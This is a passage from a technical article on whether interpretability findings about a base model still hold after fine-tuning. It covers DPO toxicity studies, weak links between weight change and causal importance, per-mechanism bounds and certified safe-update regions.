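The bounds are so loose partly because they have to allow for small changes with large effects. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early example in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium to write less toxic text with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common fine-tuning method. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every parameter vector kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original.

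To see how, write the output of an MLP layer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i^\top x)\,v_i ,$$

where neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ that determines when it is active and a value vector $v_i$ that it adds to the stream. Before training, Lee and colleagues had found value vectors that promote insults and swear words. DPO left both these value vectors and their keys almost unchanged. Instead, slight changes to many neurons in earlier layers added up to a shift in $x$, so that the toxic neurons were less active. Multiplying just seven of the toxic neurons' key vectors by ten brought the toxicity score back to 0.458.

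Here the components of the toxic mechanism survived fine-tuning, but on these prompts the mechanism no longer had its old effect. A researcher who compared the weights and argued from how little they had changed would have concluded that the mechanism survived, and would have missed the change in its effect.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The value vectors before and after training again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. Setting the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-training activations reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, so the original explanation was incomplete. Most of the drop came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, roughly half towards toxicity and half away from it. In Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.241, although most neurons' activations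 shifted by an average of only 0.66%. Both studies show what small changes can do, but they used DPO on one narrow goal, so their results don't establish what chat training typically does.

Fine-tuning can also make large changes in layers that contribute little to the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (September 2026), Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task. They measured how much the attention patterns changed in each layer. They also used a fast approximation to patching to estimate how much each connection in the fine-tuned model contributes to the task, and added up the scores of the 400 strongest connections by layer.

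Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while the changes in attention were more spread out. The layers that changed most were often not the ones that mattered most, and Li, Sen and colleagues describe the relation between change and importance as weak. They checked the approximation by patching the 400 selected connections. This lowered performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random connections, so the selected connections matter more, although the random ones also had a large effect.

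This result is good evidence against assuming that a mechanism still applies because its layers are among those that changed least. It is weaker evidence that the large changes were unimportant. The study measured each layer's importance for the task, and a layer can be essential both before and after fine-tuning without being the source of the improvement. Exchanging layers between the two checkpoints would test whether the layers that changed most produced the new behaviour. The training was also narrow, and the circuits may have changed during it, as they did in other fine-tuning studies.

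### Bounds for one mechanism

A claim about two copying heads doesn't require a bound for the whole model. It depends only on those heads, their inputs and the path from their outputs to the answer, and a bound for these alone can be much tighter. Ignoring rescaling, a head's direct contribution to the lead $D$ of the right answer over the suggestion is $u^\top o$, where $o$ is the head's output and $u$ is the direction in the stream that raises $D$. If post-training moves the output by at most $\rho$ and doesn't change $u$, the contribution changes by at most $\|u\|\rho$. This bound avoids the factor of $10^{264}$ because it leaves out the other layers. With invented values of $\|u\| = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and an original contribution of −2, the head's direct contribution still lowers $D$ by between 1.5 and 2.5.

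A bound on the change in the toxic neurons' own weights would have been very small, but it would have missed the effect of DPO completely, because DPO changed the neurons' input. So $\rho$ has to allow for every change that earlier layers can make to the heads' input, and a separate argument has to cover later layers that might cancel the heads' output.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, approach the problem from the other end. They fix a property, such as accuracy on an existing task, and look for a region $T$ of weights around the original model in which every setting has the property:

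$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta \quad\text{for all } \theta'\in T,$$

where $\phi$ is a penalty, such as the error rate, and the average is over a stated distribution of inputs. Any later update that stays inside $T$ is safe in this sense, whatever data or training method produced it. If an update leaves the region, the developer can move the weights back to the nearest point inside. The region always exists if the original model has the property, but it may contain only that model, so the hard part is finding one large enough for useful training. The researchers managed this for image classifiers and for fine-tuning tasks such as hate-speech classification.

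For a mechanism claim, $\phi$ could measure how far the effect of the two heads departs from its original value. A chat model whose weights lie inside the region would then have the mechanism, with no need for a new search. But the guarantee covers an average over a stated distribution, so it can miss a change that appears only on a rare trigger, as an average divergence can. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also have to estimate that average from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. It is an open question whether anyone could certify a region wide enough to contain a real chat model after several stages of training on many kinds of conversation, and the Lipschitz results give little reason for optimism.

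A large measured change is a useful warning. When base-trained sparse autoencoders failed on Gemma 1 2B, the researchers attributed the failure to an unusually large difference in weights. Distances and cosines take little compute, so they are a sensible way to decide which layers and models to check first. However, a large change is only a warning, because the kind of rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe would change most of the weights without changing any of the model's answers.

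### Claims about untested inputs

A tight bound on how much fine-tuning changed a mechanism and its inputs could support the claim that the chat model still has the mechanism, without any intervention in that model, although intervening is far easier when the weights are public. For monitoring, the margin guarantee preserves a probe's readings but not its error rate. Bounds are least informative about interventions, because they limit how much an effect can have changed but don't measure side effects.

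Bounds are most attractive as evidence that something is absent, because a proof can cover every input in a stated set, including attacks that nobody has devised yet. No other kind of evidence considered here can do this, even in principle.

To rule out a behaviour in a chat model using a limit on its divergence from the base model, a developer would need that limit to hold for each prompt separately, not just on average, and to be derived from the weights, not from a sample of prompts. The developer would also need a proven limit on how often the base model shows the behaviour on each of those prompts, because the divergence limit only restricts how far the chat model can be from the base model. If the base model's rate is instead estimated from 30,000 trials in which the behaviour never appeared, the conclusion about the chat model applies only to inputs like the ones in those trials.
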